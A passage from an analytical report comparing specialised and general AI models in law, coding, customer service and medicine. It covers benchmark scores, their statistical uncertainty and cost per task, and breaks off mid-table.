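The lead lasted less than nine months. In May 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that seven models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, now outperformed its originally tested system on BigLaw Bench. Later general models scored even higher.

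| When published | System | BigLaw Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Harvey's proprietary models | 74% |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 85.02% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 89.22% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 | about 90% |

The Gemini score comes from Google (2025) and the GPT-5 score from Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey's BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025), which reported Harvey's own analysis. In the May 2025 comparison, Harvey had built the general models into its software and tuned them, so some of the improvement may have been Harvey's work. But Harvey reports in *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) that base models' scores rose from 60% to 90%, so the models themselves improved a great deal.

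For example, general models picked up the knowledge needed for one task on the test, which is to separate statements that US evidence law doesn't count as hearsay from hearsay that a court may still admit. Many early models mixed up the two groups, and some swapped them entirely. In May 2025 Harvey still named hearsay as a weakness of Gemini 2.5 Pro. By February 2026 it reported that most models got the task right, especially when they could search the web.

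People often say that these results forced Harvey to scrap its custom model. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, an investment research note, makes this claim and names Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the models that beat it. Harvey's own announcement confirms that general models had overtaken its system, but it doesn't mention the case-law model or a decision to drop it. The best evidence that Harvey dropped the model is a help page that Harvey (2025) updated in November, which lists only general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the main models it uses. Such a list could leave out a model used only for research, but this one omits a model that had been central to Harvey's plans 18 months earlier.

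### Why Harvey tried again

In March 2026, *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) still presented Harvey's use of three laboratories' general models as a deliberate strategy. Five months later, Harvey announced Tenet. In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Harvey says further training hadn't been worth doing before because the gains "quickly got absorbed by the next pre-trained model", but that competitive open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 have changed that.

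This explains why Harvey can now afford to specialise a model, but not why the next general model won't catch up again. A strong base model can't be the whole answer, since the custom model of 2024 was built on GPT-4, which was also very strong. But Harvey now has the weights of its base model and can repeat the training when a better open model appears, whereas in 2024 it needed OpenAI's help. The 2024 project also added knowledge of court decisions, which general models could later get by learning more or by searching. Tenet's training instead rewards completing long assignments, which may be harder to learn from text alone, although the big laboratories also train their models to do this.

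Harvey isn't the only one to return to the idea. Artificial Lawyer reported in June that the law firm Kirkland was hiring people with experience of running clusters of AI chips, and took this as a strong hint that the firm would train open models too. Thomson Reuters has since published its own open-weight model, described in the *Thomson Technical Report*.

### The Legal Agent Benchmark

General models were scoring 90% on BigLaw Bench, so Harvey needed a harder test. In May 2026 it released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. In each task, an AI agent reads a folder of client documents and writes a finished memo, marked-up contract or spreadsheet. Harvey published most of the tasks and kept a separate set of 120 private for scoring.

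The main score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. A model that meets 49 of a task's 50 criteria gets no credit for that task. Harvey justifies this by arguing that one missed point can make a legal document unusable, as when a memo on a company sale overlooks the contract a buyer could cancel.

A small difference in how often a model meets each criterion therefore produces a large difference in the all-pass rate. If a model meets each criterion with probability p, independently of the others, it passes a task with n criteria with probability pⁿ. For 50 criteria:

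| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of passing the task |
|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |

Models do somewhat better than the formula predicts, because their mistakes cluster in the hardest tasks. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria in November. If its mistakes had been spread evenly, it would have met every criterion on about 15% of tasks, but it did so on 27%.

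Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) report very low pass rates in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 5.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 2.1%. A different model came first in each of three groups of practice areas, so they concluded that no single model is best for all legal work. That may well be true, but with pass rates this low, a model could lead a group by passing only one or two more tasks than the others.

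The first results also suggest that legal training might teach models to check and revise their drafts. Agents that did so had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, and those that never went back to their draft had rates 1.2 points lower. These habits don't require much legal knowledge, and a general model could learn them from any long office task, which is a reason to expect a lead based on them to shrink.

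Harvey's decision to publish LAB may shrink the lead faster. In the Sequoia interview, the company says that laboratories increasingly report LAB scores when they release models, and that outsiders send corrections. Harvey's launch post said researchers were already using LAB to explore training open models further. Its more than a thousand realistic legal tasks with expert grading are useful training material for anyone, including the developers of Tenet's competitors.

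### What Tenet gained

Fireworks AI, which helped train Tenet, gives exact scores for Harvey's model and its base.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB, private tasks | 10.8% | 19.7% | 8.9 |
| LAB Contracts, private tasks | 9.3% | 11.3% | 2.0 |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% | 15.2 |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% | 6.2 |

The last two, the outside tests from Mercor and Crosby, are better evidence than Harvey's own two, whose tasks have the same structure as the practice tasks.

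Only 6.5 points of the APEX gain came from the training. The other 8.7 came from Harvey's harness, which alone had lifted plain K3 to 67.5%. The harness also raised Claude Fable 5's published score of 67.4% by "7.7%". If that means percentage points, Fable 5 would reach about 75% and beat Tenet. If it means a relative increase, Fable 5 would reach 72.6% and fall just short. Harvey disclosed all of this, but chose Mercor's published scores for its main comparison.

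Redline Bench gives a cleaner comparison because Harvey ran Tenet in Crosby's standard setup. The model negotiates a contract over several rounds by marking up the document, and a grader checks its changes against criteria written by lawyers. Tenet's gain of about six points matches the part of its APEX gain that came from training.

On LAB itself, Harvey tested Tenet and Vals AI tested K3. Harvey also gave Tenet a "finish" tool, which an agent uses to declare its work complete, and didn't publish Tenet's score without it. gmagazine (2026), which reposted a check of Harvey's claims by the news site MarkTechPost, points out that the tool's effect is unknown. K3's score rose by about two points, from 10.8% to 12.9%, when Vals AI later added the same tool along with several other fixes. By that rough estimate, the changes together probably explain only a small part of Tenet's nine-point gain.

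Harvey says Tenet has the best score of any model on LAB Contracts, but Harvey wrote the test and ran all the models itself. The test has 50 private tasks, so each task is worth two points, and Tenet's gain over K3 is too small to mean much.

Harvey also says Tenet came second on LAB. According to gmagazine, the leader at the time was Meta's general model Muse Spark 1.1, with 20.0% on Vals AI's board. The 0.3-point gap is about a third of one task, so the two were effectively tied. Tenet had nearly doubled its base model's score to catch the leader, but it never led the best general model on LAB.

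Harvey was more careful with some other checks. Mercor tested Tenet on 100 private questions on legal knowledge, and Harvey saw neither the questions nor the answers. Harvey reported that Tenet scored 36.8% on the hard part of Scale AI's professional reasoning test against K3's 36.0%, a difference it called statistically insignificant. So the training seems to have improved how the model carries out legal assignments without adding much legal knowledge, as Harvey intended.

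### The model that reads documents

Harvey trained a separate model for its Review Table product, which lets a lawyer ask the same questions of up to 10,000 documents at once. If a client wants to know which of 3,000 leases allow the landlord to raise the rent, the software fills in a table with one row per lease, and each cell needs a short answer and a citation to the supporting clause.

Harvey worked with Applied Compute to train the open model GLM-5.2 further on synthetic and public documents chosen to expose weaknesses in frontier models. The model trained inside the Review Table software, with the same search results and formatting rules it would have in use. It learned to leave a cell blank when a question didn't apply to a document, and to cite the clause that mattered instead of padding the answer with several. According to Harvey, the model beat the strongest other models by 3.6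 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citation quality, at about a tenth of the cost per cell.

Harvey doesn't name the models that its own model beat, so the lead is hard to track. But this lead may well last longer than Tenet's. General models improve quickly at long assignments because laboratories compete on them, and the laboratories now have a public target in LAB. Nobody competes to fill in Harvey's tables in Harvey's format, and Harvey can retrain its model whenever it changes the product. A general model that caught up on quality would also have to match the price, which matters because a table with 3,000 rows and 20 columns has 60,000 cells to fill.

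Harvey's model for reviewing acquisition files had an even larger lead. After training, it met 60.1% of the criteria, while none of the general models or coding agents Harvey tried met more than 43.8%. Here too, the only scores are Harvey's own.

### Two leaderboards in November

Tenet tied with the best general model in August. Vals AI has since tested 44 models on an updated version of LAB's private tasks. In its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), dated 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.08%, ahead of Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open with 25.00% each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.25% and Kimi K3 scored 12.92%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5.00%, ranking 37th.

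Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade every task, and the score is the average of their all-pass rates. Argon's 27.08% is therefore an average of 32.5 tasks out of 120.

Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, runs its own version of the same benchmark with three newer judges. Its latest version adds a check for hallucinations, meaning statements that the client's documents don't support. If the model's document contains one serious enough to mislead a reader, it scores zero for that task, even if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* reports that Harvey's studies with legal professionals found hallucinations to be a main factor in which documents the professionals preferred.

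The check changes the order a good deal. For models with several settings, the table gives the highest score that Artificial Analysis lists.

| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Serious hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.08% | not in top 15 | – |
| Muse Spark Open | 25.00% | not in top 15 | – |
| Muse Wonder | 23.75% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.33% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
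| Qwen4 Max | 21.25% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.92% | not in top 15 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.08% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% | 7.2% | 0.75 |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | not listed | 20.8% | 0.03 |

OpenAI's two general models score almost the same on both boards, while the scores of Meta's Muse Wonder models fall by around half. The pattern fits the hallucination check well, but the judges and the harness also differ, so the check may not be the only cause. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria on Artificial Analysis's board, more than any other model in the top 15, but it averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task and its final score was 8.9%. A model can do well on criteria alone by including everything a checklist might ask for, even if it makes things up.

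Astra for Law ranks first on Artificial Analysis's board. It combines the same general weights as GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index, so the best specialised legal product on either list has no specialised weights.

No direct comparison between Tenet and the current general models exists. Tenet is on neither leaderboard, and because it is proprietary, outsiders can't test it without Harvey's permission. Tenet's 19.7% from August can't be fairly compared with Argon's 27.08% from November. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could meet and replaced a wrong document, and Vals AI changed the software and ran every model again. Artificial Analysis also says its current scores aren't comparable with its earlier ones.

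Kimi K3's results allow a rough estimate of Tenet's current score, because Vals AI tested K3 both times. Tenet scored 8.9 points more than K3 in August. Adding that to K3's November score gives 21.8%, which would put Tenet about sixth on the current board, behind Argon and four models in the Muse family. This assumes that Tenet would have gained as much from the fixes as K3 did, and each of the numbers has a sizeable error. The estimate also doesn't cover Artificial Analysis's version, since nobody has published a count of Tenet's hallucinations.

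Another of Harvey's specialised models has probably lost its earlier lead. Harvey and Applied Compute trained the open model GLM-5.1 on legal tasks and reported that it met 91.3% of LAB's criteria, more than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, according to ZenML's *Post-Training a Frontier Legal AI Agent Through Full-Stack Optimization* (2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra met about 94% on both boards. The versions again differ, but one would expect a gap of that size if general models had overtaken it.

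### How much of this is chance

With only 120 tasks, a model's score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the set. The usual measure of this is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 20%, this is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 120), or about 3.7 percentage points. If someone wrote a fresh set of 120 similar tasks, the same model would score between roughly 13% and 27% about 95 times in 100.

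The standard error of the gap between two models is larger than the error on either score, because both scores vary. Each figure below is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. A common rule is to take a gap seriously when it is at least twice its standard error.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenet over Kimi K3 (August) | 8.9 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
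| Gemini 4 Argon over Muse Spark Open | 2.1 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon over GPT-6.2 Astra | 10.8 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Muse Spark Open over GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.8 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon over Kimi K3 | 14.2 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra over Kimi K3 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra over Claude Fable 5.2 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Astra for Law over GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis) | 5.8 | 4.9 | 1.2 |

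Argon is clearly ahead of Kimi K3, and Fable 5.2 is clearly behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Argon's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is barely statistically significant, and with 44 models on the leaderboard, some gaps of that size will arise by chance. The order of the top few models means very little, and so does Astra for Law's lead over plain GPT-6.2 Astra, at least on this test.

Tenet's gain over K3 falls just short of the rule, but the rule is too strict here because both models did the same tasks. If Tenet also passed most of the tasks K3 passed, the error on the gap would be closer to three points than five. Harvey could settle this by publishing which tasks each model passed. Tenet also gained on APEX and Redline Bench, so the training very probably helped.

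The estimate that Tenet would now come sixth is much weaker. Argon would be about five points ahead of it, which is roughly one standard error, so Tenet may have fallen well behind the best general models or may still be level with them.

### What would settle it

The most useful test would be for Vals AI or Artificial Analysis to run the August version of Tenet on the current tasks, with the same software and judges as the other models. Rerunning K3, its base model, alongside it would show whether the training still adds nine points. Running each model several times would reduce the effect of luck.

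Even that might not show a difference between Tenet and Argon. To distinguish a score of 20% from one of 25%, a test would need about 550 tasks if each model had its own set, or about 320 if both did the same tasks and got different results on a fifth of them. Harvey says it is extending LAB to more countries and practice areas, so a larger private set may be possible. Its tasks would have to be new, because any laboratory may have trained on the public ones.

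Harvey's case for trying again depends on being able to repeat the training, so a second run should test a new Tenet built on a newer base. A better general base may not by itself produce a better legal model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the stronger successor to K3, scored 11.67% on Vals AI's leaderboard, slightly below K3's 12.92%. If its licence allows this use, Muse Spark Open would be a more promising base, since it already scores 25% without any legal training from Harvey.

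Training time is also a problem. Tenet took two months to train, so if Harvey had started again when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, it would finish in early January. Between August and November, the best score on Vals AI's board rose by seven points, though about two of those probably reflect changes to the test, judging by K3's improvement. To stay level, Harvey would need each round of training to improve its model by more than general models improve during that round, and so far there is only one round to judge from.

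Comparisons by lawyers, like those of 2024, would also help, since LAB scores don't seem to decide which model Harvey uses. In OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published a month after Tenet's launch, Harvey says it uses GPT-6 Astra, a general model, to draft documents for lawyers, and praises it for better formatting and for using more of a case's background. GPT-6 Astra passed 7.08% of the tasks on Vals AI's board, fewer than plain Kimi K3.

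## Coding, customer service and medicine: results of other specialised models

Outsiders cannot test Tenet, but they have repeatedly tested Composer, a coding model from Cursor. Cursor makes software that lets developers write code alongside AI agents, and it also offers general models from Anthropic, Google and others. Composer is available only inside Cursor's products, but independent testers can use it there. In customer service and medicine, most of the figures come from the companies that train the models.

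### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. Moonshot confirmed that Composer 2 is built on K2.5 in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), adding that Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks AI under a commercial agreement. Secondary accounts disagree about the base model.

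Cursor first resumed pretraining on text that was mostly code. It also tried this on a smaller Qwen model and found that the versions that predicted code better after this training earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on coding tasks inside a copy of Cursor's product. Cursor updated all the parameters instead of training an adapter. It did not divide by the group's standard deviation, to avoid exaggerating tiny differences. It also used extra rewards and penalties to discourage bad habits, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

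To measure progress, Cursor built a test, CursorBench, from its own engineers' coding sessions. In one task, an engineer complains that a job reported failure even though its second and third attempts worked. The agent has to read the code and production logs, ignore unrelated warnings, and work out that a build tool translated the code incorrectly. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public tests Cursor examined, and has much shorter instructions.

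The table gives percentage scores from March. Brackets hold the score that the model's own developer reported, where Cursor lists one.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (its base) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |

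Composer 2 came second to GPT-5.4 on Cursor's own test and beat its base model, Moonshot's K2.5, by 25 points. On the two public tests it beat K2.5 by 9 and 14 points, or by less than 1 point and by 11 points using Moonshot's own scores for K2.5. A larger gain on Cursor's test is expected, since a specialist should gain most on the work it trained for, but it suggests that Composer learned a good deal about working in Cursor in particular, as well as about programming.

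An outside test shows a similar gain. The team behind Next.js, a framework for building websites, tests coding agents on tasks that use it. In April, Composer 2 completed 57% of the tasks and Kimi K2.5 completed 18%, though they ran in different harnesses. When the agents could read the framework's documentation, Composer 2 completed 71% and Kimi K2.5 completed 46%, so part of Composer 2's advantage was knowledge that a general model could look up. By June, Kimi K2.6, a newer general model from Moonshot, had reached 75% with the documentation.

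### Composer's lead on price

Composer 2.5 followed in May, also built on Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's product page, *Composer*, Cursor's additional training accounted for 85% of the computing that went into the model, far more than a light fine-tune would use.

Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) ranked the model third on the company's index of coding agents, with 62 points. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their higher-effort settings did better, with 66 and 65, but they cost $4.10 and $4.82 per task, compared with 7 cents for the standard version of Composer. The result strongly supports the case for specialised open models, since an independent tester found nearly the same quality for about a sixtieth of the price.

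In May, Composer 2.5 ranked above GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at medium effort, but it fell below both after Artificial Analysis revised the index to include a software engineering test called DeepSWE. In Cursor, Composer scored 38 on the revised index, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 46 and 45 at medium effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code and Cursor CLI*. Composer solved 16% of the DeepSWE tasks, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Opus 4.7. It was still far cheaper, at $0.08 a task compared with $2.01 for GPT-5.5 and $2.68 for Opus 4.7.

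On Cursor's own test, the gap widened as new general models came out and the tasks became longer. Cursor changed the test each time, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Version of CursorBench | Composer 2.5 | Best general model shown | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (May) | 63.2% | Opus 4.7, 64.8% | 1.6 |
| 3.2 (July) | 56.1% | Fable 5, 70.5% | 14.4 |
| 4.0 (November) | 27.7% | Opus 5.5, 57.8% | 30.1 |

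In July, Composer cost 44 cents a task on Cursor's list, and still no cheaper model scored higher. Kimi K3, which had just come out, scored 60.8% at its highest setting but cost $2.70 a task.

By November that advantage had probably gone too. Cursor listed Composer at 68 cents a task, and 11 entries for general models cost less and scored higher. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, scored 30.9% at its lowest setting for 8 cents a task, and 42.3% at a higher setting for 32 cents.

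However, it is unclear from the list which version of Composer was priced. Cursor sells a fast version, the default, at six times the price of the standard one. If 68 cents is the price of the fast version, the standard one would cost about 11 cents, and only Haiku's lowest setting would beat it on both cost and quality. Either way, a small general model had matched the specialist on both within about six months.

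This comparison is slightly unfair to the specialised model, because Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5 and Moonshot has since published much stronger models. A new Composer on a newer base might well close some of the gap. But the argument for specialising assumes that the company will keep retraining, and Cursor's attention had moved elsewhere.

### Cursor's move to a general model

In July Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it trained with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX AI arm that develops the Grok models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the company's first model built for more than software engineering. Composer 2.5 was a coding specialist, but for Grok 4.5 the companies kept the training data "deliberately broader", adding science problems, research papers and other office work.

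The training data also included trillions of tokens from Cursor that record how developers and agents work on code. Their owner used these private records to train a general model, although supporters of specialised models usually expect such data to favour specialists.

On the July version of CursorBench, Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% at $1.51 a task, about 11 points above Composer 2.5. Part of that gap is spurious because Grok's training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which the test's tasks are drawn from. Cursor couldn't say how much this had helped.

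SpaceX then bought Cursor in August and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that its command-line tool also supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight ones, while access to OpenAI's models is only temporary. The technology news site tbreak notes that the main coding tools now belong to three companies that have their own general models: SpaceX has Cursor, OpenAI has Codex and Anthropic has Claude Code.

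Later Grok models have continued to become more general-purpose. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports scores in electrical engineering, office work, law and medicine as well as programming. Grok 4.7 scored 19.6% on Harvey's legal benchmark, almost exactly what Tenet scored in August, though the versions of the test may differ. On the November version of CursorBench it scored 46.3%, nearly 19 points above Composer 2.5. At the setting that produced this score, it cost $6.01 a task, much more than Composer 2.5.

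A general model replaced Composer, the best-known specialised coding model, at the top of Cursor's range. Cursor said in July that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and would release more models of that size. In early December Composer 2.5 was still on sale, with no successor. The change of direction came before Cursor's sale to SpaceX was complete, so the new owner can't be the whole explanation. Cursor had already begun working with SpaceXAI on a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times as much computing power.

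Cursor's return to general models is therefore unusual, because it helped to build the general model instead of paying for access to one. Few companies with a specialised model could do the same. An insurer whose claims model fell 30 points behind would switch back to a supplier such as Anthropic.

### Intercom's Fin Apex

Intercom sells customer service software, including an AI agent called Fin that answers customers' questions. The first version of Fin ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and in 2024 Intercom switched to Anthropic's Claude after a demanding internal test, according to Fortune (2024). With Claude, Fin resolved 51% of issues on average.

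In March 2026 Intercom replaced the general model that wrote Fin's answers with its own, Fin Apex 1.0. *Intercom's Fin Apex Beats GPT-5.4 and Claude at Customer Service*, an account of the launch on the minor site Intelligibberish, reports that Intercom started from an open-weight model it wouldn't name and trained it further on its customer service records. The main measure is the resolution rate, the share of issues that Fin resolves without human help. These are Intercom's figures, as VentureBeat reported them.

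| Model | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Fin Apex 1.0 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% |

Fin handles more than two million conversations a week, so a two-point lead means about 40,000 fewer go to a person each week. Intercom could also measure that lead quickly. If it randomly assigned about 4,000 conversations to each model, the gap would be twice its standard error. Fin handles that many conversations in less than an hour, whereas Harvey's benchmark has 120 private tasks in total.

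Fin's average rose from 51% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, but it would have reached 71% with GPT-5.4 instead of the specialised model. If the 2024 and 2026 averages measure the same thing, better general models and improvements to Fin's software account for about 20 of the 22 points, and the specialised model accounts for two.

Intercom also chose which general models to compare. It tested Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 was already available and appears in Cursor's results from the same month. A two-point lead is small enough that one new release could remove it.

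Intercom also reports that Apex answers in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than any competitor, invents facts 65% less often than Sonnet 4.6, and is far cheaper than the alternatives. Sonnet had the lowest resolution rate of the three general models, so one of the others may invent facts less often than it does. A specialised model that only matched general models on resolution could still be worth using for its speed and low cost, which are harder for a large general model to match.

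Intercom's most striking example is a large gaming company whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%, cutting unresolved conversations by 22%. Intercom says it had never seen a single improvement produce such a jump, so other customers presumably gained less.

Apex 2.0 has since replaced the first version as Intercom's most capable model for writing answers. According to Fin's website, it produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and 16.5% fewer invented facts. Like C3 AI's results, these figures compare a specialised model with its own predecessor, so they don't show how it performs against GPT-6.2 or Claude Opus 5.5.

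A model could raise its resolution rate by discouraging customers, because someone who gives up and closes the window doesn't need a human agent either. Counting only resolutions that the customer confirms would prevent much of this. Intercom may do so, since the figures for Apex 2.0 use the word "confirmed".

### Decagon's small models

Decagon, which also sells AI agents for customer service, specialises models more heavily than Intercom does. It began with closed models. According to OpenAI, Decagon fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite customers' questions before the software searched for answers. *Introducing Decagon Labs* (Lu, 2026) reports that by March 2026, more than 80% of Decagon's model traffic ran on models it had trained itself.

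Decagon has since raised the figure to 90%. Its stated reason is that customers won't wait eight seconds for each reply, so the models have to be small and fast. Small models need heavy fine-tuning on the exact task to be good enough, and Decagon says the leading laboratories don't really sell that combination of small models and heavy fine-tuning. Open weights were therefore its only option, and the savings were secondary.

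Speed matters because delays add up when an agent makes several model calls. Suppose an agent calls a model four times before each reply: to rewrite the question, choose a document, draft an answer and check it against company policy. The customer waits eight seconds if each call takes two seconds, but only two seconds if each call takes half a second. This is close to the kind of agent Belcak and colleagues had in mind.

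Press reports, including Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, describe the 80% figure as a share of customer queries, but Lu wrote of model traffic. If each query takes four calls, three to small specialised models and one to a general model, the specialised models handle 75% of the calls, yet a general model takes part in every query. The newer 90% figure may use a third unit, since ZenML's *Building Production AI Agents at Enterprise Scale with Open Source Models* (2026) describes it as a share of workflows. The rise from 80% to 90% may therefore not be a ten-point rise in any single measure.

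Lu also claims that Decagon's models outperform the best general ones on its customers' work. That is Decagon's own judgement, though it has a strong incentive to be right, because customers can compare its agents with Intercom's. Decagon's *The Resource Hub* lists three new models announced in less than a month: Alto, a voice model released in November, which Decagon credits with raising resolution by more than five points; an open model for audio decisions; and Arcus, a model for customer conversations, on 3 December. Decagon released Arcus with a test called adherence-bench. If the test is public, outsiders could finally run general models on the kind of work Decagon does.

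### Abridge and clinical models

There are no results yet in medicine. Abridge, whose software turns doctors' conversations with patients into clinical notes, was building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights in September, according to Constantin. Abridge has not published a comparison, so the project shows only that a large medical software company thinks the work is worth trying.

The medical comparisons described earlier are weak evidence about Abridge's chances, because most of them test whether a model can answer questions. A model that writes notes has to decide which parts of a twenty-minute conversation belong in the record and leave out anything the patient didn't say. Baichuan-M3's is probably the most relevant earlier result, because its medical training helped on open-ended tasks, which include writing.

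General models are also improving at clinical work. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical reasoning, Grok 4.6 scored 48.5% and its successor, Grok 4.7, scored 56.7%. Fable 5.1 scored 62.1%, the highest of the four models Cursor listed. Cursor attributes Grok 4.7's improvement to a larger base model and longer training on tasks that take many hours, and does not mention medical training. General models may therefore gain several points while a company spends six months on a clinical model.

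Feedback is also slower in medicine. A doctor's corrections to a draft note provide useful feedback, but only on mistakes the doctor notices. If the note leaves out a symptom that seemed unimportant, nobody may find out for months.

### What the successes have in common

The models already in daily use handle a very large volume of work. Fin, for example, handles 620 conversations in a little over three minutes. Their owners also soon learn whether an attempt succeeded, because they can see whether a developer keeps the code or a customer asks for a human. Cursor uses developers' reactions directly as rewards, and has released improved versions of Composer several times a day. OpenEvidence, by contrast, had to recruit physicians by email to judge answers to its 620 questions.

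High volume also makes the savings large enough to pay for the training. Saving a few cents per task matters far more to a firm with two million conversations a week than to one that handles 500 claims a month. All three companies could also define a numerical measure of success before they started, so they could tell whether training was working.

These conditions better explain why a company can build a useful specialised model than how long its lead will last. Composer met all of them and still fell behind, probably because every large laboratory competes hard on coding. Fin's lead is smaller but may last longer, because laboratories have less reason to train their models on the refund policies of Intercom's customers.

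The known cases are also a biased sample, because companies publish successes more readily than failures. Cursor launched Composer 2 with a detailed technical report. Less than four months later, when a better Composer had already replaced it, Cursor removed the model's documentation. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which records changes to such pages, covered the removal in one line. A company that gave up on its specialised model and went back to renting a general one might leave just as little public record, so the share of attempts that fail is very hard to estimate.

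Cursor has been more open than most about its own model's decline. Its November table put Composer 2.5 in 73rd place out of 81. The December version, CursorBench 4.1, omits Composer, but it also omits every model from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, so Cursor may simply have shortened the list.

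## What each approach costs per finished task

Cursor's leaderboard lists a cost per task beside every score, which helps a buyer more than a price per token does. But that figure excludes the cost of training the model and of paying people to find and fix its failures. Including these costs can change which model is cheapest.

### Why the price per token misleads

The bill for a task depends on how much text the model gets through as well as on the price:

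cost per task = average price per token × tokens used

In Vals AI's November results on Harvey's legal benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $9.00 per task and Kimi K3 cost $4.14. K3.1 Pro's average price was about half as much, at 28 cents per million tokens compared with 55 cents, but it used 32 million tokens per task and K3 used 7.5 million. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost more than twice as much per task as GPT-6.2 Astra because it used 12 times as many tokens, even though its average price per token was a fifth of Astra's.

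These averages are far below list prices such as K3's $3 per million input tokens, because an agent sends the record of its work back to the model at every step, and suppliers charge much less for text the model has already processed (cached input). *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, breaks down the use of K3 at its low-effort setting:

| Type of token | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
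|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

The shares imply that K3's output costs about 50 times as much per token as its cached input. A model that generates slightly more output than another can therefore cost more overall, even with the same input documents.

Some of the output is reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees. In the tool-use tests in *Switchcraft* (2026), GPT-5 nano wrote an average of 272 output tokens, of which 206 were hidden reasoning. Models also split text into tokens differently. The small open model Qwen-3.5-9B used about twice as many input tokens as OpenAI's models for the same requests, so at the same price per token its input would have cost about twice as much.

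*The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which the model with the lower list price ended up costing more in about a third of 336 comparisons.

Specialised training can reduce the number of tokens a task takes as well as the price of each token. When Harvey trained a small model on an invented law firm's files, the model used 58% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed, because it no longer reread the same folders for every question. It earned 190.8 grading points per 100,000 tokens, compared with 129.3 for the most economical frontier model. That gain is much smaller than the 90% cut in cost per query that Harvey reports, so most of the saving probably came from cheaper tokens.

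### Dividing by the success rate

If a model passes one task in four, a company that repeats each task until it passes will pay for four attempts on average. So:

cost per passed task = cost per attempt ÷ pass rate

Vals AI's figures give:

| Model | Cost per attempt | Pass rate | Cost per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | $0.12 | 25.00% | $0.48 |
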